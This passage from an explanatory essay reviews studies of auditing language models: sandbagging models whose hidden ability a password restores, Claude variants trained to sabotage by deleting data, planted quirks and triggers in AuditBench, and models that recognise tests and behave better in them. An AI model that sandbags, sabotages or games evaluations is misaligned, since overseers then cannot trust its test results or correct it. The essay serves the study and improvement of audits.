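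Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set searchers a harder problem, which was to find models that were *sandbagging*, or hiding an ability by doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. A password in the prompt restored the hidden ability, which showed that the model still had it. The team could also give the three harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to trigger false alarms.

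The searching team had three or four members and 160 person-hours. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagging model and wrongly labelling all three harmless ones as sandbagging. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, the team got two right.

The most useful result was that retraining on a single correct example of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Retraining sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. With only ten models, including five from a practice round, and one searching team, the study is too small to provide a reliable detection rate.

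Auditors did better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, where the models did not try to hide anything. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to study the results and identified all five correctly.

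The agent's own report identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but the averages hid this evidence, as they hid Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The comparison was unusually difficult because even the harmless versions misbehaved more than the Claude models that customers use. If the saboteurs had been compared with a normal Claude model, the agent's scores would have exposed all three.

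### Which tools find planted flaws

AuditBench allows many more trials. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by training each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, in four ways. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and listed ten suspicions each time. An investigation succeeded if any of the ten was right.

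| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Flaw found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| A way to push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper that starts the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| A helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that gives the model plain text to continue | 58.0% |

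Some tools made the agent perform worse. With ordinary chat alone, it identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. When it also had Petri's reports, it did so in only 37, because it followed the reports' suggestions and explored less on its own. Pushing models to be honest often made them confess to faults they did not have.

A tool can reveal a trigger, as one did for the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely found this flaw through chat, and tools for reading the model's internal activity did not help. But when the agent made the model write the user's messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, a trace of the training data. The agent then posed as people from different AI companies and saw that the model's responses differed. It identified the flaw in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model.

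These success rates are generous because the scoring didn't penalize the agent's wrong suspicions. In a real audit, someone would have to check all ten suspicions. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is weak by current standards, so newer agents would probably find more.

A detection rate also shows how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose one model in ten has a certain serious flaw, and audits detect it with probability d and never raise a false alarm. The chance that a model has the flaw even though it passed is

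0.1 × (1 − d) ÷ [0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9].

Passing an audit with the best tool in the table (d = 0.58) lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 4.5%. Passing with chat alone lowers it to 6.7%. For the AuditBench models whose training made them hardest to audit, the average detection rate across tools was 22.2%, so passing lowers the chance only to 8%.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

All these figures apply to natural flaws only if those are about as easy to find as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted flaws may be easier to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour changes only a small part of its internal activity.

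In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model matters. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

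How easily the investigator could find a quirk still depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. One tool, an *activation oracle*, is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. With it, the investigator identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases on average. The rate was only 10.8% when the researchers used the most realistic method, which worked the quirk into data from the model's original training. It was 16.3% for models that learned the quirk by training on another model's answers.

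A gap this large would raise the earlier estimate from 40 natural flaws to about 150. If natural flaws were harder to find than planted ones in the same proportion, the 30 that the testers found would be only about 20% of the total. The real gap may be different, because these were small models with harmless quirks.

Planting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that make the flaw harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. On average, the models' chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become much less natural. Among 19 of the models with quirks, a tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).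 Planted flaws may therefore be easier or harder to find than natural ones, depending on the training method and the tool.

Researchers also have to check that the planted flaw works. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes such a check on 13 smaller AuditBench models. Each model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so the other six may have had no working flaw for an auditor to find.

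A company could test its auditors on natural flaws by keeping old models whose problems were discovered only after release. This sample would also be biased, since it would leave out flaws that nobody has noticed, but it would contain flaws that nobody designed.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a server stops in the same way whether an engineer or a storm cuts its power. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured how well models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Across pairs containing one record of each kind, four open models gave the test the higher score about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The leading closed models also did well above chance. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost never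 showing awareness of being tested to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

A model's recognising a test matters to an auditor only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes a quick experiment that tempted Anthropic's models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single task.

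In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, so an auditor who relied on the tests would have judged them too harshly. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its score considerably, and giving it a false purpose lowered it.

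The two findings may be compatible. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned a test and added that it measured behaviour, a strong hint about its purpose. A model that guesses the purpose correctly can give the answer the tester wants, but a wrong guess may make it fail the test even though it would have behaved acceptably in real use.

Anthropic looks for this effect inside its models. In 43% of the audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated investigator judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. The blogger cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not report whether this made behaviour better or worse. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*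 (2026), an outside evaluator once declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

As an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real situations, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. It would then misbehave in only 0.4% of tests. Its chance of passing 300 tests in a row would be 0.996³⁰⁰ ≈ 30%, compared with 0.2% for a model that never recognises a test. If it passed, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 1% for its failure rate, which is half the true rate.

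*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that test scores alone cannot show how far a model's behaviour in tests differs from its behaviour in use. Auditors therefore also need evidence from real use. They can also make tests more realistic. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the tests continue from recordings of real work sessions, and a judge compares the result with a real session and tries to tell which is real. Netflix experiments on live traffic for a similar reason. However, a model that has learned to recognise today's tests may learn to recognise more realistic ones too.

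### When the backup makes the same mistake

A spare server protects a company when another server breaks, but a second copy of a model doesn't protect against a learned flaw, because it has the same weights and therefore the same flaw. The copies may give different answers when the software picks words at random, so a vote among them can correct occasional mistakes, but not an error they all learned.

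Using different models helps more, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each answer 5% of questions wrongly, and a vote fails when at least two of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, the vote fails on

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

of questions. Now suppose that 2% of questions mislead all three models, perhaps because they learned the same false claim from the same website. Each model's other errors are still independent.

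| How the errors are related | Vote fails |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.7% |
| All three wrong on the same 2% of questions | 2.3% |
| All errors shared | 5% |

The shared mistakes triple the vote's failure rate, although each model is as accurate as before. Adding more models with the same weakness would hardly help, because the vote would still fail on those 2%. This is a common-mode failure, like that of the safety sensors described at the start.

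Real models share many mistakes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, or about 5%. That is about 2.5 times the number expected from the usual measure of correlation between models, although the ratio is uncertain because 17 is a small number. A company that checked its models only in pairs would have underestimated how often they all fail together.

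Voting can be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct models were sometimes outvoted. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. This makes mistakes harder to catch, because disagreement between models could prompt a person to look more closely.

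Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that suppliers train on overlapping public data and sometimes start from the same base model.

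Diversity still helps somewhat. Five models in *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) shared only part of their failures on 500 calculation problems, with correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites an experiment in which a vote among three versions of a program, all written by AI agents, cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if the models failed independently.

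Engineers can estimate the benefit for their own system before relying on it by giving both models questions with known answers and counting how often the second model repeats the first one's mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of measure, counting the cases where two models give the same wrong answer. If the first model makes 100 mistakes and the second repeats 60 of them, comparing their answers would reveal at most 40, even if the second model is right 95% of the time overall.
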